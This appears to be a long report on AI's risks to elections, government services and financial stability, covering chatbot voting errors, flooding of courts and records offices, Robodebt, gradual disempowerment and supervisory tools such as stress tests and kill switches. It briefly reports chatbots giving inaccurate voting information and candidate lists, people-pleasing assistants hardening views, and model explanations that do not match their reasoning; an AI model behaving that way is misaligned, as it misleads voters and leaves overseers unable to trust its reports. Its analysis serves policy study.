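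Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report on a test that put common search questions about 63 close races to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers on voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about 33 percent for Claude, 25 percent for Copilot and 10 percent for ChatGPT. Voting questions asked in Spanish got no usable answer 32 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

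Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). The nonprofit behind the test said it had got comparable results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. NPR ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for when pressed (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

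If 8 percent of adults each asked one question about voting logistics, and 5.9 percent of them got a misleading answer, about one adult in 200 would be affected. Many of these people would check elsewhere or vote anyway. Random mistakes would cost every candidate some votes. They would hurt one side more only if its supporters used the worst chatbots more, or if the mistakes were concentrated in places where it was strong.

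Shared sources make such a concentration more likely. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) described more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses in every US county. The chatbots listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and they often took wrong information from websites that also appeared to be partly AI-generated. One bad page about a county could therefore mislead the users of several chatbots at once. A local election office could find such an error by asking the main chatbots a few questions every week, which would be less work than correcting it voter by voter.

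### Do shared models narrow opinions?

A chatbot can influence opinions even if all its facts are correct. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side were more likely to argue for that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it.

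If millions of people use the same assistant, their opinions could become more alike. Language models often express a narrower range of opinions than the public does. When Santurkar and colleagues gave language models questions from opinion polls, one OpenAI model expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time. In an experiment with about 300 writers, Doshi and Hauser found that readers preferred stories written with ideas from AI, but those stories were more similar to each other.

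These studies show that AI can narrow the range of what people write in a single task, but nobody has shown that it has narrowed the range of opinions in a whole country. Borrowing a plot does not change a writer's political opinions, whereas Jakesch and colleagues found a change in the opinions themselves. Some convergence might even help a divided country reach agreement. It would do harm if it removed objections that a majority needed to hear, or if the company that trained the model could choose the opinion people converged on.

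### The sceptics' case

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because misinformation has never been in short supply. Its reach depends instead on how much attention people have, which sources they trust and whether they want to read it. In the 2016 US election, for example, 1 percent of Twitter users in one study accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to fake news sources. If AI doubled the number of false articles, those users could not double their reading time, and most other people would still see very few.

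Better fakes may not make much difference, because people who want to believe a story often accept a crude one. Political persuasion is also difficult. Kalla and Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits and phone calls, and their best estimate of its effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections was zero. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay found little evidence that generative AI had changed the results of the 2024 elections.

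Other evidence from 2024 supports them. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found only 16 viral AI fakes during the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. The quick exposure of the fake Connolly video suggests that trusted news organisations could still correct a fake in 2025.

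Romania is the hardest case for the sceptics. In December 2024 its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the winner, Călin Georgescu. Paid influencers and networks of accounts seem to have mattered much more than generative AI, and nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed. Even so, suspicion of manipulation was enough to cancel a national vote. The system recovered, and Romania elected a president five months later, but many of Georgescu's supporters believed the annulment had stolen the election from him.

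The sceptics' argument is stronger for fake articles and recordings, which compete for attention, than for chatbots, whose users have already chosen to read the answer and often trust it. The 2024 elections are also a poor test of chatbots' influence on voters, since fewer people used them then and the models were less persuasive. The finding that ordinary campaigning has small effects may not apply to a source that people consult every day for work, health and shopping as well as politics.

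### What an undetected effect would look like

A slight slant in a popular chatbot might leave nothing that looks unusual, whereas a successful fake leaves a recording that journalists can examine. Suppose one voter in five uses the chatbot for political questions, and it leads 2.5 percent of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Then 0.5 percent of all voters switch, which changes the margin between the candidates by one percentage point. Trump won Wisconsin in 2024 by slightly less than that, about 0.9 points. Opinion polls often miss by two or three points, so analysts would probably attribute a one-point change to ordinary polling error.

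A survey could detect a difference of 2.5 points between users and non-users, but it would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of doing so. Showing that the chatbot caused the difference would be harder, because people choose which chatbot they use. If users of one chatbot are younger or live in larger cities, they would vote differently from other people even if the chatbot never mentioned politics.

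Model updates offer a better test. Researchers could interview the same people every month and ask which chatbot they use. If one company updated its model and its users' opinions then shifted toward the new model's answers, while other people's opinions stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the model affected opinion. Researchers would also need to ask the chatbots the same political questions every day and save the answers, because they could not recreate those answers once an old model was gone.

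Damage to trust would happen more slowly and be harder to attribute to AI. Politicians would lose less support over real recordings than they used to, and fewer voters on the losing side would believe the official count. Surveys can measure both, but politicians who deny election results can produce the same pattern without AI.

An AI company could measure its influence more precisely by giving randomly chosen users slightly different answers and later asking how they voted. The company would then be experimenting on an election, and the public would depend on it to report the results.

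## Government capacity and citizens' bargaining power

Between elections, people deal with their government through benefit claims, appeals, lawsuits, complaints and comments on proposed rules. AI can generate these submissions faster than officials can read them. It could also make governments less dependent on citizens' work and taxes, which would give officials less reason to listen to them. Offices are already being overloaded on a modest scale, but the loss of bargaining power is still mostly a prediction.

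### Government as a loop

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes government as a loop with three stages. At the input stage, citizens send demands and information by voting, suing, protesting or filling in forms. At the processing stage, officials, judges and legislators turn these into decisions. At the feedback stage, these decision-makers publish and explain their decisions, so that people can contest them and work out what to ask for next. The loop fails if citizens' input stops affecting decisions, or if people can't understand a decision well enough to challenge it.

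The table lists the seven failure modes and roughly where each causes harm. The last column covers alignment, meaning training a model to behave as its developers and users intend.

| Failure mode | What happens | Place in the loop | Would better alignment help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | People who use similar models describe problems in the same few ways | Input | Partly, but today's methods help cause it |
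| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that aim to please harden users' existing views | Input | Partly |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap submissions use up officials' time | Processing | No |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible claims appear faster than anyone can check them | Processing | Only against blatant fakes |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how a decision came about | Between processing and feedback | Partly |
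| Normative centralisation | Governments take on values that a developer built into its model | Processing | No, because the model is working as designed |
| Power concentration | Institutions need citizens less and AI companies more | The whole loop | No |

Several of these can happen even if every AI output is acceptable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a public consultation with strict identity checks, so that each letter comes from a real person. Officials used to take a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer knew or cared a lot about the subject. That sign is worthless once chatbots write most of the letters. Yet no letter is false or abusive, so a safety test that examined the model's answers one at a time would find nothing wrong.

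### When writing is cheap and reading is not

Writing an appeal used to take an evening or require a lawyer, so many people with a reasonable case never sent one. Public offices came to rely on many people not appealing. AI removes most of the effort of writing an appeal, but an official still has to read it, and the law often requires a reply.

Take a tribunal with one judge, who can decide 100 appeals a month. If appeals arrive at random and vary in how long they take, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average number of open cases:

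average open appeals = arrivals / (capacity − arrivals)

The formula works only while arrivals stay below capacity. Above that point, the backlog has no stable average and grows as long as the imbalance lasts.

| Appeals arriving per month | Appeals the judge can decide per month | Open appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 9 on average |
| 95 | 100 | 19 on average |
| 99 | 100 | 99 on average |
| 110 | 100 | 10 more every month |
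| 90 | 80 | 10 more every month |
| 110 | 80 | 30 more every month |

In the last two rows, chatbots make each appeal take 25 percent longer to read, which cuts the judge's capacity from 100 to 80. The tribunal then falls behind even if the number of appeals stays the same. If more people appeal, about 360 cases pile up in a year, and a new appellant waits four and a half months. An office close to its limit also gets little warning, since going from 90 to 95 appeals adds ten open cases, while going from 95 to 99 adds eighty.

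A real backlog eventually stops growing because people give up, or because the government hires staff or changes the rules. But a tribunal that keeps up with its caseload because appellants give up is failing those appellants.

### What offices and courts report

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) conducted the widest search for such overloads in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. From 2,288 services in 12 countries, they identified 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for a surge. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of these cases. Submissions had become longer or more complicated in nine out of ten cases, and more numerous in six out of ten. In almost all cases, people had a chatbot write the text and did the rest by hand.

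Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. In Brazil, people tried to get disability benefits with AI-forged medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues looked only for positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 they collected include figures over time, some of which began rising before ChatGPT existed. The cases show that officials in many places believe they have the same problem, but not how common it is.

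Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts and found that the share brought by people without a lawyer rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterwards. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in a larger set of federal court records. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy cannot prove AI caused the rise.

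Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, come closer to an answer by using prisoners, who seldom have access to chatbots, as a comparison group. Across 89 court districts, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier trend. Something other than chatbots that affected only people outside prison could still explain part of this increase.

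In Cohen-Sasson's data, total court filings per quarter were only 2.9 percent higher after ChatGPT's release, partly because the number of cases with lawyers fell slightly. Judges may still have more work, since Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases now contain more motions, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. The new litigants don't seem to gain much. Courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson's text analysis flagged as probably AI-written, compared with 53.6 percent of similar unflagged ones.

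Requests for public records are rising too, and companies send many of them. US federal agencies received a record 1.7 million in a year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). One researcher concluded that AI wrote all or part of at least 29 percent of the requests the Department of Education received in July. Two firms that sell leads to government suppliers each send about 180,000 requests a year. The law department of Chautauqua County, New York, asked for $105,982 to employ another paralegal, according to Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026). The ICO, Britain's information regulator, acknowledges in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI-written requests can be very long and repetitive, but public bodies must answer them if they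 are valid.

In June 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region was considering a plan to phase out gas appliances. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated through CiviClick, an AI-powered campaigning platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* reported that most items on the agency's agenda draw fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5, though nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed writers, at least three said they had not written, according to campaigners quoted in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The danger was that board members would mistake one consultant's campaign for widespread public opposition.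 This was a bigger problem than the work of reading the comments, which mostly made the same demand.

### Fees, limits and faster offices

The quickest way to stop a flood of submissions is to make submitting harder again. Australia has considered bringing back fees for information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work in most cases, as they did in earlier surges, and therefore see no severe risk to governments' operations. They worry more about who gets shut out. A $50 fee would hardly deter a company that hopes to win a contract, but it may stop a claimant who is owed $200. A monthly limit for each verified person would be fairer, but it requires a digital identity system and wouldn't stop someone from sending a 4,000-page letter.

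Governments can also use AI to read faster. In 21 of the 84 cases they introduced AI tools, for instance to sort public comments or detect forged certificates. If software that summarises files cut the judge's time per appeal by a third, the tribunal's capacity would rise from 80 to 120 a month, enough for all 110 appeals. But if a summary leaves out the decisive fact, an appellant can lose without the judge noticing the omission. If every tribunal buys the same software, the same kind of appellant may lose in all of them.

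Higher demand can be legitimate. Many people never claim benefits they are entitled to because the forms are too difficult, and some governments budget on the assumption that they won't. By guiding these people through the forms, a chatbot helps them get what they are legally owed. Part of the surge in demand then consists of valid claims that the government had avoided paying.

### Decisions that nobody can check

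When officials automate decisions as well as reading, citizens need a way to find out why a decision went against them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give three reasons why AI makes this difficult. A model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer. When a system makes millions of decisions, people don't have time to review them one by one. And the company that owns the model may keep its workings secret, whereas a court can order an official to testify.

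Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is among the best-documented failures of automated administration. It used a simple calculation, not generative AI, that spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. Officials then asked people to disprove these debts, often with payslips that were years old.

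At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, as many as staff had previously handled in a year. The government unlawfully claimed around A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Members of a review tribunal had been finding such debts invalid since 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed the method. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients never heard of them. The scheme stopped only after the government conceded a court case in November 2019.

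A system built on a language model would share Robodebt's speed, lack of staff and reversed burden of proof. Individual appeals would also be as weak as they were under Robodebt, where they corrected single debts but left the rule in place. Lawyers could write Robodebt's averaging rule on one line and show that it was wrong for anybody with irregular work. A language model's calculation can't be written out this way, and it may treat two similar claimants differently, so lawyers would find it harder to prove a common error. Officials could make this easier by recording the model version, instructions and evidence behind each decision, then rerunning disputed cases with one fact changed.

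### Values that come with the model

A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model should discuss, refuse and treat as reasonable. Developers set these out in documents they call constitutions or model specifications. A health ministry might, for example, use a foreign model to summarise public comments on assisted dying. If the model's rules make it cautious about suicide, it may tone down the comments in favour. Officials who read the summary might not notice this effect, which the ministry never chose. An update to the model could also change the summaries even if public opinion stayed the same.

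Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contrast this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country knows it is being pressured when it loses access to SWIFT, but it may not realise that it is absorbing a developer's defaults. They accept that customers can adjust many of these defaults, and that one capable country could adapt an open-weight model for neighbours who share its language. Somebody would still have to decide whose values to put in. They don't document a government whose decisions changed in this way, so the harm remains conjectural. A ministry could look for it with little effort by giving the same comments to two models from different countries and to a few staff.

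### When a state no longer needs its people

Late or unexplained decisions weaken citizens' influence, but the government still has reasons to care about its citizens. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove those reasons. People influence a state deliberately by voting and protesting, but they also have influence because the state cannot run without their taxes, their work in offices and factories, and soldiers and police who will obey orders. According to one well-known historical account, this need is a large part of why states extended schooling and political rights.

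Workers can put pressure on a government by striking. Suppose a government collects $60 billion a year in taxes on wages. If half the workforce stops working for a month, the government loses about $2.5 billion in revenue, along with whatever those people would have produced. If AI later does most of the work and wage taxes bring in only $6 billion a year, the same strike costs the government $0.25 billion and few services stop. The workers' votes would count as much as before, but the government would lose less by ignoring the workers.

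Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the use of force. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, so a ruler who automates the police removes an unwritten check on their power. Each ministry, army or company adopts AI because its rivals have done so, and people lose influence as a side effect, even if nobody plans it and the AI follows its instructions.

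Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI profits to pay everybody an income would solve the economic problem by making citizens depend on the state just when the state has stopped depending on them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that societies used to recover from a concentration of power in one area by pushing back in another. For example, when the rich captured a government, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. But AI might weaken people's economic, political, military and cultural leverage at the same time.

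In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but have little say. In the worst version, they cannot secure land, energy or food because these go to more productive uses. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible, though that end point is conjecture. In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for more than a century, so the process has barely begun, if at all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises the assumption in such scenarios that AI progress continues without interruption.

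### An economy run by a few companies

In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a related tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with extreme consequences. In this scenario, governments that fear falling behind China and badly need growth exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and give them money and protection. The companies then use these advantages to buy up power stations, chipmakers and the businesses that use AI. They can also raise prices for the firms they don't buy, because a firm that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its work around one model has little choice but to pay, even if the price doubles.

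Once layoffs have shrunk income tax revenue, the government has to negotiate with the few companies that still have money to tax, which turns their economic power into political power. Carvalho suggests that these companies could deny access to their models to a critic or, in what would amount to a strike, to a whole country.

Much of this depends on a few companies keeping the best models to themselves. Carvalho thought that cheap open models would reduce the danger. Open models have since stayed within months of the leaders in some important skills, although a few organisations still control the chips and data centres. Carvalho's other main worry is that elites will abandon public schools and welfare once they no longer need healthy, educated workers. This worry applies even if the AI market is competitive, because a cheap model can replace a worker as well as an expensive one can. To limit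 both dangers, Carvalho proposes stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and national AI systems outside the United States.

### Would votes, courts and ownership hold?

The political strength of pensioners is a problem for the theory. They do little paid work, do not serve in the army and pay less tax than workers, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Carvalho makes the same point in passing, noting how hard it would be to end Social Security in the United States. Votes alone evidently protect a large group quite well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire one day. There is no known democracy in which almost everyone is in the pensioners' position.

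Robodebt partly supports both sides. Its victims had about as little economic leverage as citizens can have, but the courts still forced the government to stop and repay them. That took more than three years and relied on lawyers, judges and journalists whom the government could not replace.

Owning assets such as shares might give people an income that doesn't depend on a job or the government's goodwill. At present it would protect only some people, because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. Property rights also have value only while courts enforce them, so ownership can't be people's final safeguard.

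The closest historical comparison is with states that fund themselves with oil or minerals instead of taxes. Kulveit et al. and Guzman Piedrahita et al. both cite research that finds such states less accountable to their citizens. But the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who tracked countries over long periods, found in 2011 that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that oil did hold back democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters whether the profits from AI go to governments or stay with the companies.

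Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that resource wealth does more to keep dictators in power than to create them, which is reassuring for countries that already hold fair elections. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its people to work and pay taxes.

AI could also make citizens better at using the powers they keep. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan dealt with fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. In 2024 it brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and AI software combined their proposals the same day. The proposals included making platforms liable for such advertisements. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Random selection also kept out the mass submissions that overwhelm open consultations.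 However, the assembly dealt with a single, fairly uncontroversial issue, and the government itself had called it.

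## Applying the tools of financial and safety supervision to AI

In 2008 financial regulators learned that a system can fail even when most of its firms look sound. They have since developed macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable rather than individual firms. Safety engineers have their own methods for aircraft, reactors and oil platforms. Central banks and legislators now want to apply both sets of tools to AI. These tools rely on data that each industry spent decades collecting, and much of the equivalent data for AI doesn't exist.

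### Scoring the most important firms

Each November, international regulators list the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. There were 29 in 2025. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores banks in five equally weighted categories: size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity. In each category, a bank's score is its share of the total for all the large banks in the sample:

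overall score = sum of the bank's five shares / 5

A bank that scores at least 1.3 percent joins the list and must hold extra capital worth 1 to 3.5 percent of its risk-adjusted assets.

The table applies the same method to two invented model providers. One runs a popular chatbot, and the other sells a model that checks payments for fraud.

| Category | Possible measure for AI | Chatbot company | Fraud checker |
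|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of all requests to models | 50% | 2% |
| Interconnectedness | Share of the firms that build on a model | 15% | 8% |
| Substitutability | Share of critical tasks that no rival could take over within a day | 5% | 60% |
| Complexity | Share of long chains of agents' actions | 10% | 10% |
| Cross-border activity | Share of use outside the provider's home country | 45% | 5% |
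| Overall score | | 25% | 17% |

The chatbot company scores higher, even though its loss would mostly be a nuisance and losing the fraud checker could stop payments. The Basel rules would widen the gap by capping the substitutability score at 5 percent, which lowers the fraud checker's overall score to 6 percent.

Scores based on shares also don't measure growth. If every hospital and bank doubled its use of AI, no provider's score would change. And in a sample of only ten providers, the average score would be 10 percent, far above the threshold for banks. A regulator would therefore also need an absolute measure, such as how many hours payments could continue without the provider.

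Banks must report the figures used to calculate their systemic-importance scores, while most of the equivalent figures for AI are trade secrets. Requiring extra capital doesn't transfer well to AI either, because capital absorbs financial losses but does not restore a failed service.

### A threshold of training computation

The EU chose a number that is easier to obtain, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word fragment the model learns from. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion word fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the amount of text would put it above. A developer knows this figure before the model has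 any customers, so its legal duties can begin before release.

The figure does not reflect who will use the model, so it can catch a huge model that few organisations use and miss the small, widely installed ones that worry Hacker and colleagues. They add that more efficient training and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, had already made the threshold a poor guide to capability before the EU could fully apply it. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of business users, but they interpret the rules as allowing this only if the model is among the most advanced.

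California's law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Such a wide gap suggests that neither figure is based on measurements of harm.

Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. An old platform stays covered as long as enough people use it. But a threshold based on users would still be more likely to cover a chatbot company than a fraud checker.

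### Designating critical suppliers

Financial regulators can find dependence on technology suppliers more directly through contracts. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how three EU authorities combined these registers and assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily customers could replace it. Suppliers could object before the authorities designated any as critical.

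In November 2025 the authorities designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). None of the 19 was a specialist AI developer. Officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December 2026 suggested that this may change, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

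There is good reason to supervise suppliers. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, reported that outside companies caused about a third of the technology failures in the first annual report under DORA. But registers of contracts can omit a supplier's own suppliers. Cloudflare was not on the EU's list of critical technology providers, although it had an outage on the day the authorities published the list. *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that regulators could reach such companies by examining how designated suppliers choose subcontractors. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, also report doubts about how far EU supervisors can control American cloud companies through their European subsidiaries.

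In Britain the Treasury decides which companies to designate as critical third parties, usually on the regulators' advice. It first designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, 2026, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*), and oversight began on 13 July 2026. By November it had designated nine companies (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves and report incidents.

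British oversight covers only the resilience of services supplied to financial firms. A model could run without interruption, give every bank the same wrong credit score, and still pass most resilience tests. Cecchetti and colleagues similarly object that DORA does not consider the systemic risks that suppliers themselves create.

### How much one firm adds to the danger

Value at risk is the loss that a firm exceeds only rarely, for example in 1 percent of weeks. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier extended it to the whole financial system with a measure they called CoVaR, the system's value at risk when a particular firm is in a given condition:

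firm's contribution = CoVaR when the firm is in distress − CoVaR when the firm is in its normal state

Suppose that when a bank is operating normally, the financial system loses more than $50 billion in only 1 percent of weeks. When the bank is in distress, the loss exceeded in 1 percent of weeks rises to $80 billion. The bank's contribution is the difference, $30 billion. This does not prove that the bank caused the extra loss, because the same shock may have hit everyone.

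Economists estimate CoVaR from years of market prices. Even for banks the data are thin, since ten years contain only about five weeks in the worst 1 percent. Some model providers have little or no share price history, and others belong to companies such as Google, whose share price depends largely on advertising. Share prices also measure only shareholders' losses. If an AI failure delays hospital treatment, the harm to patients affects the provider's share price only if investors expect the provider to lose customers or pay compensation.

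Supervisors also know roughly which banks owe money to which others. Nobody keeps a similar record of which decisions depend on which model.

A central bank could apply the same idea to failed payments. If 0.5 percent of card payments fail in the worst 1 percent of normal hours, and 4 percent fail in the worst 1 percent of hours when a model provider is down, the provider contributes 3.5 percentage points. The central bank would need records from hundreds of hours of outages to estimate this, and the estimate would not include damage from a model that kept running but gave wrong answers.

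### Insuring against the same fault everywhere

Insurers have long covered disasters that hit many customers at once. Their catastrophe models simulate thousands of storms or earthquakes, place each on a map of insured buildings, estimate the damage and calculate who pays. To use this method for AI, an insurer would replace the map with a list of each customer's AI providers, model versions and update times.

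An insurer needs larger reserves when a shared fault can cause many of its clients to lose money at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 firms that each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not the losses are linked. If the losses are independent, claims stay below $20 million in roughly 299 years out of 300. If they all come from a fault in one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

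An insurer can normally limit its storm losses by covering both Florida and Japan, since one storm won't hit both. But a faulty AI update can affect customers in both places at once. Insurers also have more than a century of storm records, but no record of a severe, widespread AI failure from which to estimate how often one might occur.

Insurers do have scenarios for cloud computing. In 2018 Lloyd's of London and the modelling firm AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost US businesses roughly $7 billion to $15 billion. Insurers would pay only about a fifth of that, so premiums would reflect a small part of the damage, although insurers could use discounts to encourage customers to keep a backup. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that if a few insurers sold most of the protection against AI failures, those insurers could become a systemic risk themselves.

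### Testing many firms together

A stress test estimates how firms or a system would fare in a severe, specified scenario. In the usual bank stress test, supervisors describe a recession and check whether each bank would still have enough capital. In an operational stress test, the scenario is the loss of a service, and supervisors mainly want to know how long recovery would take.

Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at many firms as more likely, and to get better at testing for it in advance. Testing firms separately can underestimate recovery times when they rely on the same supplier. For example, ten banks might each plan to call the same repair company, which needs four days for a job and can handle three banks at a time. A bank that failed alone would recover in four days, but if all ten failed together, the last would take 16 days.

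A second round of the exercise could show how the banks react when they learn that the repair company is busy. Breeden says the Bank of England already has experience of market simulations in which firms respond to each other's actions over several rounds.

Supervisors can draw on past recessions to design a scenario for bank capital, but they have no comparable experience of a major AI provider failing for two weeks. They also can't tell from documents whether a bank's staff remember how to do the job by hand, so the bank has to turn the model off for a day to find out. To test for shared errors, a supervisor could give several banks a copy of their model with a deliberate fault and time how long each takes to notice it. The banks would have to run this test away from real customers.

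### Pausing the system

Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. In the United States, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes the market for the day. The pause gives people time to find out what has happened.

Cecchetti and colleagues expect markets full of AI traders to need more trading halts, perhaps with AI helping to manage them. But they cite research finding that prices become more volatile near the threshold for a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Trading may also move to countries with looser rules. Breeden suggested exploring market-wide guardrails, similar to kill switches, that could limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

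Outside financial markets, pausing a system can do more harm than the fault that prompted the pause. Investors still own their shares while an exchange is closed, but a hospital that loses its AI software may have to turn patients away. AI also lacks a single number, like a share index, that falls when a model starts making mistakes. For most services, going back to a model's previous version would be safer than switching the model off. Any central switch would need strong protection, because an attacker who gained control of it could cause an outage.

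### Near misses and safety cases

Airlines learn from accidents that almost happened. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system for American pilots and air traffic controllers to report mistakes, with some protection from penalties. Investigators can then spot a confusing runway sign before it causes a crash.

Incident reporting rules are weaker in AI law than in financial and safety supervision. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found the same two gaps that other researchers had identified in EU and Californian law: companies had no duty to report near misses, and authorities had no way to combine related incidents that were individually too small to report. The second gap matters more for systemic risk. If one faulty update leads 500 banks to block 20 valid transfers each, 10,000 customers are affected, but each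 bank may have too few failures to report.

In high-hazard industries, operators often have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular installation is safe enough for its intended use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to argue that a model cannot cause a specified disaster, or that its safeguards would prevent it.

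A safety case is harder to write for a general-purpose model because the developer doesn't know everything customers will do with it. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that the team behind its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed serious dangers. Even a good safety case for one bank's system doesn't cover the risk of every bank's system failing at the same time.

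### Recovering a failed bank's services

When a bank runs out of money, deposit insurance protects most customers and special debt can absorb the losses of the largest banks. No similar arrangement exists for a bank that has money but whose computers don't work. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether regulators should require one, and gave three options.

| Option | How it works | How AI complicates it |
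|---|---|---|
| Another bank takes over basic functions | Customers can still get cash and make payments | The second bank may use the same model provider |
| Completely separate backup | The bank switches to a system that shares nothing with the first | A backup that uses the same model has the same flaws |
| Rebuilding from "bare metal" | Staff wipe the computers and reinstall everything from clean copies | The bank has no copy of a model that the provider keeps private |

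The first option has a precedent in Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022. Participating banks equipped branches with generators and backup communications to keep serving people during blackouts. Banks would need to agree in advance on how to share account records, because reaching agreement during a cyberattack is much harder.

Separate backups protect against more kinds of failure, but a second version of everything is expensive. The backup for an AI system can be simpler than another advanced model. A bank could keep a simple set of lending rules and enough loan officers to apply them, provided the officers did so often enough to stay in practice. The bank could also store an open-weight model offline to make rebuilding possible.

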